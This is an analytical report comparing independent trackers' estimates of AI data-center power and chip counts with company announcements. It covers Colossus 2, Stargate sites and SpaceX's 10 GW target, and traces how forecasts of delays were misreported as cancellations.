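| Assumed chip | IT power per chip | Number of chips | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,454 W | 70,900 | 71,000 H100e |
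| Trainium2 | 871 W | 118,300 | 78,000 H100e |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 49,300 | 125,000 H100e |
| GB300 | 2,216 W | 46,500 | 117,000 H100e |

Confusing the two Blackwell chips barely changes the estimate of compute, but mistaking a GB200 for an H100 would lower it by more than 40%, even if the power figure were exactly right. The one-quarter lag therefore matters most when a building opens just as its owner is switching to a new generation of chips.

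Epoch AI's database marks each chip type and number as either a company disclosure or an estimate. For Abilene's third and fourth buildings, it lists 100,800 B300s, and both the type and the number are estimates. The buildings had the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers, which suggested the same number of servers with more power per server. B300 sales were also rising. The inference is reasonable, but that many chips in GB300 servers would need about 223 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI lists 206 MW for the two buildings. Either the buildings hold fewer chips or each chip uses less power than the formula assumes.

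Power figures can also reveal mistakes in a published chip count. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* gives a planned total of 400,000 GB200 boards at Abilene, or 800,000 Blackwell accelerators. A GB200 board holds two GPUs, but companies often use "GB200" to mean a single GPU. With 800,000 GPUs, the campus would need about 1.7 GW of IT power, far more than the 1.2 GW of facility power given in the same article. With 400,000, it would need 836 MW of IT power and about 1.2 GW of facility power, so the planned total is almost certainly 400,000 GPUs.

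### The chips that trackers have not located

Epoch AI compared the sites it tracks with chip sales and estimated that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI compute. The estimate is for December 3, 2026, and has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The compute missing from the database could therefore range from about a quarter of the amount it covers to more than twice that amount.

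The two sides of this comparison partly overlap. Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chip ownership come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon come partly from the same kind of analysis. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates the chips at a site.

Some of the gap is by design, because the database mostly excludes data centers that opened before 2024. Its coverage outside the United States is also still expanding, and sites under 100 MW are easy to miss. One company's chips can be spread across many sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Abilene, its only operational Stargate campus, had 255,000. The other 85% or so was mostly in data centers that belonged to OpenAI's cloud providers.

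Coverage is better for chips when their owner concentrates them at a few sites. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses, New Carlisle and one in Mississippi, held about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. That is 74% of the 1.4 million that Amazon reported soon afterwards, though the estimate for each site is uncertain.

Chips in transit or awaiting installation are another possible explanation. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation. Purchases were growing so fast that even this delay would leave a large share of chips not yet running at any time. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025 was running, and 74% of Meta's. If similar shares applied to the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold worldwide by then, normal delays would have left 5 to 6 million not yet running, or five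 to six times the compute of the whole Abilene campus.

These percentages are calculated from the assumed delay, not from a count of idle chips, and there is little direct evidence for the delay. CoreWeave has disclosed an installation time of about three months, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025. But many GB200 systems reportedly waited for months in early 2025 because their racks had heating problems.

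Applying one typical delay to every chip can also give the wrong count. Suppose the total number of chips sold doubles in a year, from 1 million to 2 million. If two-thirds of chips start running a year after they are sold and the rest start immediately, about 1.33 million are running at the end of that year. An analyst who assumed the typical one-year delay for every chip would count only 1 million, missing a quarter of the chips running.

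Epoch AI compares its sites with deployed chips, so normal deployment delays should not explain the missing 54%, though longer delays could explain some of it. If a tenth of the chips it counts as deployed were in storage, its coverage would rise from 46% to 51%.

Some chips have had to wait for power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that his problem was a lack of "warm shells", buildings that are ready for chips. TechRadar reports him as saying that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" without power. In the longer quotation in Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025), Nadella is more cautious at first, saying that "you may actually have" such chips, but he then adds that this was his problem. He did not say how many chips were waiting.

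More recent reports are also hard to turn into a quantity. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports an allegation that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some of its sites had no electricity for them. The Guardian reported in August 2026 that internal documents showed Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed by mid-year. Microsoft rejected the newspaper's estimates as inaccurate, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*.

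Epoch AI argues that widespread storage of chips could not last, because companies would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install. This argument is persuasive over several years but less so over a few quarters, when a company may keep buying to secure its place in the queue. Stored chips could therefore be a significant part of the gap at times, but older, smaller and undiscovered sites probably account for more of it.

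## Announced dates against independent estimates at individual sites

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. News articles repeated the one-gigawatt figure as fact, including Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* and Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world* (2026).

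Two days later, Epoch AI disputed this in a post with a satellite image of the site. It wrote that Colossus 2 was running but "likely won't reach 1 GW of power until May", because it lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling at 350 MW. 3DTested (2026) carries a copy of the article with both posts. The article includes no reply from xAI. It reports a response from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that also described the launch as possibly phased, but this is not evidence of the site's actual capacity.

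### Was Colossus 2 a gigawatt site in January?

The best later evidence is SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, which describes a first cluster at Colossus 2 of about 210 MW, a second of 220 MW, and an expansion of over 400 MW that was not yet fully operational. The filing gives no calendar dates, but Epoch AI matched the three phases to satellite images and dated them to October 19, 2025, April 6, 2026, and June 15, 2026. By those dates, only the first cluster was running when Musk posted.

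The word "gigawatt" could still have referred to something other than running chips. The table compares the main possibilities with the closest public figures.

| Possible meaning | Closest figure for January 2026 |
|---|---|
| IT power at Colossus 2 | 239 MW |
| Total facility power at Colossus 2 | 335 MW |
| Gas turbines supplying Colossus 2 | About 495 MW (February) |
| Chips installed at Colossus 2 | Between 260 and 660 MW |
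| Facility power of Colossus 1 and 2 together | 811 MW, or 1,162 MW if the second cluster was already running |
| IT power needed by 550,000 Blackwell GPUs | 1,150–1,220 MW |

Power generation would have been the most natural alternative, since xAI often installs power before chips. But Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, count only 27 turbines at the Southaven power plant in February. The plant passed 1 GW later, and by July it had 69 turbines and more than 1.2 GW.

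The range for installed chips comes from what SpaceX calls nameplate compute draw, which is the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the power each one needs. It leaves out cooling and power losses, so it is close to IT power. SpaceX reported 1.0 GW on March 31, 2026, for Colossus 1 and 2 combined. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the total six months earlier at 0.6 GW. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 MW of IT power, which leaves 0.26 GW for Colossus 2 in September and 0.66 GW in March. The January figure must lie between them. Even the March figure comes to only about 0.92 GW after adding 40% for cooling and losses.

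Even counted together, which is the most favorable reading of Musk's post, the two sites probably did not have more than a gigawatt of facility power when he wrote it. The post was also about Colossus 2, not both sites. SpaceX reports that it brought the second cluster online in 64 days, "following the initial cluster". If the 64 days began on October 19, they ended on December 22, and the two sites would have passed a gigawatt before the post. But images from January 13 show that the second cluster's new cooling array was almost complete but not finished, and 350 MW of cooling could not have supported 490 MW of IT power at full load.

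The filing therefore shows that Colossus 2 did not have a gigawatt of installed chips in January or ten weeks later. It does not explain what Musk meant, but he was most likely describing the size of the planned cluster, since 550,000 Blackwell GPUs would need a little over a gigawatt. The prospectus still calls xAI the "first company to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". It defines "gigawatt-scale" by what a site is designed for, so the claim could be true of an unfinished site.

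The claim to be first is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle reached 1 GW of facility power on March 23, before Colossus 2 did. New Carlisle may not work as a single cluster, so Musk could still claim the first 1 GW cluster, but the prospectus describes Colossus 2 as several clusters too.

Musk's promise that the site would reach 1.5 GW in April was also wrong. Epoch AI's estimate for mid-June was 1,324 MW of facility power. If Musk meant IT power, Epoch AI does not expect the site to reach 1.5 GW until February 2027, ten months late.

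### Epoch AI's forecasts of November 2025

Epoch AI's forecast for January was correct, but it had also expected Colossus 2 to be finished sooner. On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably reach 1 GW of total facility power in 2026. The table compares those forecasts with its later estimates. To avoid overstating delays, the table counts each one from the end of the month Epoch AI named.

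| Site | Forecast | Later estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 23, 2026 | Almost 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April 6 and June 15, 2026 | 1–3.5 months |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | Not reached by early December | More than 8 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached by early December | More than 6 months |
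| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 1, 2026 | 3 months |

All five forecasts were too early. The delays at the first three sites to reach a gigawatt look small because Epoch AI made the forecasts only a few months ahead. Epoch AI's forecast gave New Carlisle at most 88 more days, but it took 139. At every site, the remaining work took at least about a third longer than Epoch AI had expected.

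The results for Microsoft and Meta follow from a ranking that Epoch AI updated on November 6. Abilene ranked third with 824 MW of IT power, so every site below it had less. At a hyperscaler's peak PUE of 1.2, each of those sites had less than 989 MW of facility power.

Fairwater Atlanta may have missed the threshold for a different reason. Epoch AI marked it as borderline from the start, so the campus may have turned out smaller than expected rather than late. A forecast that a site will cross a threshold depends on estimates of both how fast it will be built and how large it will be, and either can be wrong.

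Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus 2 was probably less independent than it looked. Epoch AI reported that xAI was projecting 12 months to build the site, and 12 months from the land clearing in February 2025 is February 2026, the month in the forecast. Epoch AI could check construction progress from overhead images, but it may have taken the completion date largely from xAI.

Other forecasts in the same announcement were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its current estimate is 1,475,000. It expected the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to open in March 2026, and now dates the opening to April 16. But it has moved its estimate for completion of the whole campus from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

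Epoch AI made the forecasts and also estimated most of the later dates used to check them. If it tends to assume that a finished building is running, the forecasts and the later dates will share the same error. The later dates would then be too early, and the true delays would be longer than the table shows. Epoch AI might also be tempted to judge its own forecasts leniently, but its later dates show that those forecasts were wrong in all five cases.

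Outside evidence supports several of the results. Cleanview also dated New Carlisle's first gigawatt to March. Oracle reported that only six of Abilene's eight buildings, or about 865 MW of facility power, had been delivered by September, so July was too early. SpaceX's nameplate figures provide a check on the estimated capacity of Colossus 2.

| SpaceX's date | SpaceX's nameplate compute | Epoch AI's IT power for Colossus 1 and 2 |
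|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | 0.6 GW | 0.58 GW (October 19) |
| March 31, 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.83 GW (April 6) |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.29 GW (June 15) |
| September 30, 2026 | 1.7 GW | 1.59 GW (November 27 revision) |

Epoch AI's estimates are lower than SpaceX's figures each time, by 3% to 17%. The March gap may exist because SpaceX counts a GPU once it is installed, while Epoch AI was trying to count only those running. About 77,000 GB300s installed but not yet switched on would account for the gap. SpaceX's later figures may also include chips outside the two Colossus sites.

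This is well within Epoch AI's usual margin of error, but it is not a blind test because Epoch AI took the chip counts for Colossus 2 from SpaceX's prospectus.

### Shackelford and Milam

Trackers and developers disagreed publicly about two other Stargate sites in Texas before the deadlines had passed. Vantage's Frontier campus, with ten planned buildings, is in Shackelford County, about 20 km from the original Abilene site. SB Energy's campus is in Milam County. Both were supposed to have a first building ready in late 2026.

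Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, gives SynMax's findings from early April. At Shackelford, SynMax saw six cleared plots, only one with signs of development. It thought one building could be delivered by the end of 2026 but considered 2027 more realistic. At Milam, it saw only one building under construction.

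The companies denied any delay. OpenAI described its build-out as "on schedule", and Oracle said each data center it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". SB Energy predicted that Milam would be among the fastest builds of its type. None of these statements included a date, so they are hard to test. A project can also be on time under a private contract but miss its publicly announced date.

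Part of the disagreement is about what was due in late 2026. Tom's Hardware applies that date to the whole 1.4 GW Shackelford campus, which would make the project very late. Vantage gave the date for handing over the first building, before Oracle has filled it with chips.

The public records give more detail. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026), except for Vantage's own date.

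| | Shackelford | Milam |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | August 1, 2025 | September 27, 2025 |
| Steel on first building | Just started on January 18, 2026 | Under way by March 23, 2026 |
| Developer's date for first building | Late 2026 | October 2026 (state filing) |
| State filing for first building | February 15, 2027 | October 2026 |
| First building operational | August 15, 2027 (estimate) | No estimate |
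| Whole site operational | November 11, 2028 (estimate) | December 31, 2028 (estimate) |

The strongest evidence against the promised date at Shackelford is the state filing, which lists mid-February 2027 as the end of construction on the first building, at least six weeks after the end of 2026. The images are weaker evidence against it. By April 14, Epoch AI saw steel going up on three buildings and a roof on the first, which is more progress than SynMax had reported from early April. Some of that work may have happened between the two observations, or the two trackers may define development differently.

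Abilene's first building took a year from the start of vertical construction to full operation. At the same pace, a building at Shackelford would be fully operational in January 2027 and would be handed over empty before then. By this rough comparison, Vantage's date was ambitious but not impossible.

Epoch AI's estimate of August 2027 is much later because it adds six months to the filed completion date. That may be too cautious, because Abilene's Buildings 3 and 4 probably opened two to three months after their filed dates, or slightly more. With the same lag, Shackelford's first building would start operating around May 2027. If August is right, the building will have taken more than 24 months from land clearing, compared with 16 at Abilene.

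Epoch AI first estimated a date of about January 1, 2028 for Milam by applying its usual build time for a gigawatt site. It then used its judgment to add a year, moving the estimate to the end of 2028, because delays are more common than speedups and the usual build time is based on little evidence. Epoch AI's forecast errors at the other sites support adding some time, but the three sites that have since reached a gigawatt were less than four months late, and their forecasts were made much closer to completion.

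Neither dispute is resolved. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed no IT power at either site. Its latest sharp images were from April 13 at Shackelford and March 21 at Milam. Those images are too old to check Milam's October date, and Vantage still had a few weeks left in early December.

### Dates that developers met

SpaceX did keep to its schedule for the next phase at Colossus 2. In May 2026, it agreed to rent computing capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the capacity as "ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee". The agreement, which Anthropic can end with 90 days' notice, gave SpaceX a financial reason to finish on time.

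Epoch AI concluded from images that the 400 MW expansion was "achieved in time". It calculated that by June 15 the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Both figures are a little below the 946 MW that it lists based on SpaceX's chip counts, but the differences are small for this method.

The company's results support the same conclusion. Its nameplate compute rose by 0.4 GW between March 31 and June 30. In the next quarter, revenue at its AI division rose from $2.6 billion to $7.6 billion, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report with a translation of the earnings call. Three months of Anthropic's full fee would be $3.75 billion. Other business, including SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, contributed to the increase, so the revenue does not prove that Anthropic received all its capacity. But an increase this large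 would be hard to explain if the expansion had been badly delayed.

Meeting a date set a month or two ahead is much easier than meeting one set a year ahead. xAI's power supply is a better example of a longer forecast. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues reported that Solaris, a company that rents out gas turbines, expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. The Southaven plant alone had more than 1.1 GW of turbines on site by July 2026, at least nine months early. The comparison is inexact because some of the turbines may have come from other suppliers, and they may not all have been running. Still, xAI got turbines on site faster than its main supplier had planned.

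### SpaceX's 10 GW for 2027

SpaceX's current targets are far larger than anything it has built. On its August 2026 earnings call, SpaceX (2026) gave a target of more than 2 GW of compute by the end of the year. Musk expected the total to be closer to 10 GW than to 5 GW by the end of 2027. On October 20, he raised that forecast, saying he was confident that SpaceX would add 10 GW during 2027 to a base of 2.5 to 3 GW. He said he would be surprised if the total was below 13 GW.

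Musk also has a target of 20 GW for power and cooling, which is easy to confuse with his compute target. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026) reports that in August he assumed about a quarter of the projects would be late, leaving close to 15 GW. The surplus is meant to keep chips from sitting idle if a power plant is delayed. If 10 GW is nameplate compute, the new chips would need about 14 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

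SpaceX has recently added compute much more slowly than the target of adding 10 GW in 2027 requires. Bavto (2026) gives its nameplate compute as 400 MW in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.4 GW a year later. SpaceX added another 0.3 GW in the third quarter of 2026. Meeting the target would take an average of 2.5 GW every quarter, more than eight times that quarter's addition.

Musk said that SpaceX would install about 200,000 GB300s a month for the rest of 2026 and keep up that pace in 2027. This would be a large acceleration, since 0.3 GW in a quarter is only about 45,000 GB300s a month. But even the faster pace is not enough:

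200,000 chips × 2,216 W × 12 months ≈ 5.3 GW

SpaceX plans to use mostly Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. It could reach 10 GW with the same number of chips only if each used almost twice as much power as a GB300. If each used the same power as a GB300, SpaceX would have to install almost twice as many. If it installed a steady 200,000 GB300s a month, it would end 2027 with about 8 GW, which would meet the August target but fall about 5 GW short of the October one.

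Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues make the best case for the larger buildout. In August, they expected SpaceX to be on track for about 10 GW by the end of 2027. They point to the turbines at Southaven and to MiniHard, a new SpaceX building where vertical construction began in March 2026 and which they expected to reach 450–500 MW in about five months. They also argue that demand for computing capacity is high enough to pay for the construction, and that Nvidia might help finance it.

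Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. The authors credit xAI with building 300 MW at Colossus 1 in 122 days, but SpaceX's prospectus gives about 130 MW for that period. Chips at MiniHard were also slow to start running. SpaceX's nameplate compute rose by only 0.3 GW in the quarter when MiniHard was due to reach 450–500 MW, and Colossus 2 may account for part of that. The authors accept that building 10 GW in a year would be "a different story", because SpaceX would have to find suitable land with access to gas all over the country. Their list of possible sites is available only to paying subscribers.

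The known sites would leave SpaceX more than 10 GW short. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027, and Colossus 1 and MiniHard would bring the total to about 2.4 GW. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, is due to have 2.3 GW in 2028. To make up the shortfall, SpaceX would need the equivalent of more than four such campuses within a year.

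Money and chips could also be limits. Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, estimates from SpaceX's spending that each gigawatt costs at least $22.5 billion, so 10 GW would cost at least $225 billion. That is about $56 billion a quarter, almost three times what SpaceX spent on all its businesses, including rockets, in the third quarter of 2026. The newsletter also estimates that SpaceX's 2027 chip purchases would equal 29–58% of Nvidia's current annualized revenue, while Nvidia's largest direct customer accounts for 16%.

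Outsiders will be able to check the plan well before the end of 2027. The table lists what they should see if it is on track.

| When | What should be visible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 2.5–3 GW of nameplate compute | SpaceX's next quarterly results |
| By mid-May 2027 | Work under way on conversions with several gigawatts of capacity | Property records, permits, satellite images |
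| By June 30, 2027 | A training cluster with 440,000 Vera Rubin units at one site | Cooling and power equipment, company statements |
| Each quarter of 2027 | About 2.5 GW of new compute and $56 billion of spending | SpaceX's quarterly results |
| By late 2027 | About 14 GW of added power supply and matching cooling | Turbine counts, substations, satellite images |

The first check comes soon. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) reports that the chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expected almost 2 GW by the end of October, though some transcripts of the call have 2.2 GW, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If SpaceX reached 2.5 GW by the end of the year, it would have sped up considerably, but it would still have to speed up several times more.

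The mid-May date in the table is based on Colossus 2, which took almost eight months from land clearing to its first cluster. A conversion that starts later would have to be faster than Colossus 2 to open in 2027. New sites built at the pace of Abilene or New Carlisle would have needed their land cleared by about the end of August 2026. If SpaceX had not started several gigawatts of conversions by mid-May, 10 GW would be very unlikely, though starting them by then would not prove that it could finish them.

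The quarterly totals will be the most direct measure, but SpaceX could report meeting the target before all the capacity is usable, because nameplate compute includes installed chips that still lack power or cooling. A reported 13 GW at the end of 2027 would therefore need to be checked by comparing the chips with the cooling and generation that can support them, as Epoch AI did at Colossus 2 in January 2026.

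## How much of the planned capacity is late

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported on April 29 that Stargate had passed its 2029 goal of securing 10 GW of capacity in the United States. A week earlier, Epoch AI had cut its estimate of the capacity running at Abilene, the only Stargate campus in operation, to about 0.3 GW. Both figures can be right because secured capacity includes capacity that isn't running yet.

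A project can only be late relative to a promised date, so estimates of how much capacity is late depend on those dates. Some of them came from developers who had little more than a press release.

### From announced to operational

The table lists the usual terms for capacity, from the weakest to the strongest, with the closest example from Stargate.

| Term | What exists at that point | Stargate example |
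|---|---|---|
| Announced or planned | A public statement, sometimes without land, power or a tenant | Nearly 7 GW in September 2025 |
| Secured | No fixed meaning: possibly land, power or a contract | Over 10 GW in April 2026 |
| Contracted | Signed agreements, often for unbuilt sites | The same 10 GW, according to Bloomberg |
| Under construction | Anything from cleared land to a nearly finished building | Six sites with about 8 GW planned in April 2026 |
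| Operational | Chips installed, powered and usable | About 0.3 GW at Abilene in April 2026 |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) took "secured" to mean signed contracts. OpenAI had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that 2 GW of this came from Amazon. OpenAI's earlier term, "under development", was no clearer. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* applied it to over 5 GW, most of which came from a new agreement to develop sites.

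OpenAI secured 10 GW years ahead of its original goal but seems to have missed a later goal by a few months. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of that year. The company added so much capacity between late January and late April 2026 that it had probably not reached 10 GW by New Year.

Abilene's 0.3 GW is 3% of 10 GW, but the share in operation was probably higher. OpenAI now uses the Stargate name for all its data center plans, including projects with CoreWeave, and some of that capacity may already have been running, though OpenAI did not give a figure. At the six other US sites that Epoch AI tracked, nothing was running in April, and the site in Lordstown, Ohio, had only some cleared land.

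Across the country, far more capacity is at the announced stage than at any other. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) quotes an analysis of data from the research firm Wood Mackenzie, in which only 33% of 241 GW of disclosed capacity was under active development. Announcements are still speeding up. *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) counts 819 announcements from January to October 2026, compared with 764 in all of 2025. Announcing a project costs little, and Latitude Media reports that developers often announce several at once to see which can get permits and power first. The developers may never have intended to build them all.

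### Three estimates for 2026

Sightline Climate (2026) warned in February that much of the capacity due that year would be late. The Financial Times reported a similar finding in mid-April, using satellite data from SynMax. The investment bank Jefferies made its own count in a research note it shared with The Register.

| Firm | Sample | Finding | What counts as late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 140 projects worldwide, 16 GW due in 2026 | About 5 GW under construction; 30–50% of capacity likely to slip | Not online by the end of 2026 |
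| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 | Nearly 40% of projects likely to be late | More than three months after the promised date |
| Jefferies | 24 GW due in the US in 2026 | 12 GW under construction | No threshold, only whether construction has started |

Sightline's sample comes from a database of 777 projects above 50 MW, all announced since 2024. Its range of 30–50% is a judgment based partly on 2025, when 26% slipped. It is unclear whether that 26% is a share of capacity or of projects. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), the firm's own summary, gives it as a share of expected capacity, but Latitude Media gives it as a share of 110 projects.

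Sightline's figures also imply a larger delay than it predicted:

11 GW without visible construction / 16 GW due = 69%

Sightline gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, so a project that had not started by late February should not be finished by the end of the year. On that basis, at least 69% of the capacity would be late. Sightline may have expected some unusually fast builds, or suspected that it had overlooked some construction.

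The Financial Times compared SynMax's images with companies' public statements and with permit documents from the research firm Industrial Info Resources (IIR), according to Network World (2026). In April most of the promised dates had not yet passed, so the 40% was a forecast. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes one such forecast, for a building due on June 30, 2026. Its first structure appeared on March 3, and SynMax's model gave a median opening date of April 20, 2027, almost ten months late.

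How much capacity counts as late also depends on which announced date the analyst uses. SynMax notes that companies announce dates years ahead and then quietly move them. If a developer moves a date from June to December and opens in December, the project is six months late by the first date and on time by the second. Databases can also list dates that are later than the actual opening. In July, SynMax found a converted Bitcoin mine in operation that IIR still listed as opening on November 30. SynMax itself had estimated early October.

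Jefferies and Sightline used very different lists, but both found that half or more of the capacity due in 2026 had not been started. Sightline expected only about 12 GW in the United States, as much as Jefferies counted as already under construction.

The shares are higher for later years. Jefferies estimated that developers had not substantially started up to 80% of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028, and SynMax found no construction at over 60% of projects due in 2027, according to Delfineo (2026). Unstarted capacity is not necessarily late, because a building due in late 2028 with an 18-month build time need not start until the middle of 2027.

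### How "delayed" became "canceled"

Sightline had predicted delays, not cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that nine of the 777 projects in Sightline's database, about 1%, had been canceled. The real number may be higher because developers can drop a project without announcing it, but it would have to be much higher to justify later headlines about cancellations.

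The outlook's wording started to change the day it appeared, when Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the year's projects would be late "or may never be built at all". The added phrase had some basis, since Olivia Wang, who wrote the outlook for Sightline, had said that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an April 1 article, which Semafor summarized as saying that nearly half of the year's US projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled". Some later headlines reported this forecast as fact. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* describes a projection, but its headline is in the past tense, and Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled* repeated it. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply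 chain is delayed* used the phrase "totally cancelled" and gave planned US capacity as 12–16 GW, apparently by combining Sightline's US and worldwide figures. Wilkins, in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, put "canceled" before "delayed".

In late July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, presented Sightline's February figures as a recent outlook from Currence, the company's new name. Patrizio wrote only of delays, but AlgeriaTech cited the article and added "or canceled". By October, the claim was no longer limited to capacity planned for 2026. The headline of KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) applies it to nearly half of "all planned projects".

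Currence now makes a similar claim. In *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, Zou and Taylor predict that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built. Their prediction covers every announced project, whatever its date, and is not a count of projects that developers have canceled.

### SemiAnalysis's reply

SemiAnalysis responded in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). It reported that in six months the firm's forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by about 1% for the sites that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for colocation sites, which developers build and lease to others.

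SemiAnalysis blames the difference on Sightline's data. By SemiAnalysis's satellite-based count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at their own sites, so it argues that Sightline's total must be far too low. It suspects that Sightline mainly tracks large public announcements, which would overrepresent inexperienced developers, who are the most likely to be late.

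They also argue that nearly all the capacity at risk was at the announced stage, and that no careful forecaster would have expected it in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects such projects in 2028 or later. It considers a project past the riskiest stage once it has at least two of land, a defined source of power, and permits.

The developer of the Cloudburst campus in San Marcos, Texas, planned 1.2 GW in total but only 50 MW for 2026. Some public estimates counted the full 1.2 GW as due that year. SemiAnalysis expected even the 50 MW to be late, because work on the building shell had not begun, but a tracker that used the 1.2 GW figure would report 24 times too much late capacity.

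The criticism of Sightline's construction count is convincing, especially because Sightline's own figures are not very consistent with each other. There is less support for the accusation that the estimates are "vibe-coded", meaning that someone had an AI tool compile them from press releases. Knuhtsen and colleagues give no evidence of this, and Sightline says that analysts check what its AI system collects. Sightline had also separated announced projects from those under construction, and warned that many of the announced projects would not open in time. The two firms largely agree about speculative projects, but SemiAnalysis does not think they should count as delayed if they are never built.

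A stable forecast can still be inaccurate. Early projects can offset late ones in the total, and a forecast that is too high can stay unchanged until the year is over. SemiAnalysis says it correctly predicted CoreWeave's 1.7 GW figure for the end of 2026, but that figure was CoreWeave's guidance, which is also a forecast.

### 21 GW or 14–16 GW

A week later, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, cited SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 GW of new US capacity in 2026. SynMax disputes that figure in *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16*, although its partner IIR also had a figure of 21 GW.

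SynMax argues that about 2 GW of the 21 had not even cleared land. That would leave 19 GW, so another 3 to 5 GW would have to slip to reach SynMax's range. SynMax expects this because several gigawatts would have to open earlier than its median estimates. It also sets a ceiling. It had tracked just under 35 GW with cleared land, which it says covers nearly everything opening from 2025 to 2027. About 11 GW opened in 2025 by its count:

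35 − 11 = 24 GW for 2026 and 2027 together

If 21 GW opened in 2026, only 3 GW would be left for 2027. If the list is complete, that is a good argument against the higher forecast, but SynMax's only support for assuming so is that it sees no evidence of missing projects.

SynMax says it has made the same forecast since January, but in April it gave a different likely total for 2026, around 10 GW. The April figure may have had a narrower scope, though SynMax does not explain the difference.

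Much of the dispute could also come from the firms counting different kinds of power. Neither specifies whether its gigawatts are IT power or facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 15 GW of IT power would need 21 GW of facility power. SynMax treats the two forecasts as comparable, so this match may be a coincidence, but outsiders can't rule out that the firms are counting differently.

All these firms have a commercial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make their estimates wrong. Currence sells project data and now also scores whether announced projects are real. SynMax flies drones over sites that its subscribers choose. SemiAnalysis sells its model to investors, among others, and Jefferies produces research for investors. Currence, SynMax and SemiAnalysis benefit when customers distrust public announcements, and benefit even more when customers distrust rival trackers.

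### Ten invented projects

It is possible for 40% of projects to be late while a forecast hardly changes. Suppose developers promise to open ten data centers in 2026. In January, an analyst forecasts how much capacity will actually open, assuming that three newcomers will not open theirs that year.

| Projects | Promised | Forecast in January | Open by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from experienced builders, 300 MW each | 1,800 MW | 1,800 MW | 1,800 MW |
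| 3 from newcomers, 100 MW each | 300 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 1 with an unexpected delay, 50 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW | 0 MW |
| **Total** | **2,150 MW** | **1,850 MW** | **1,800 MW** |

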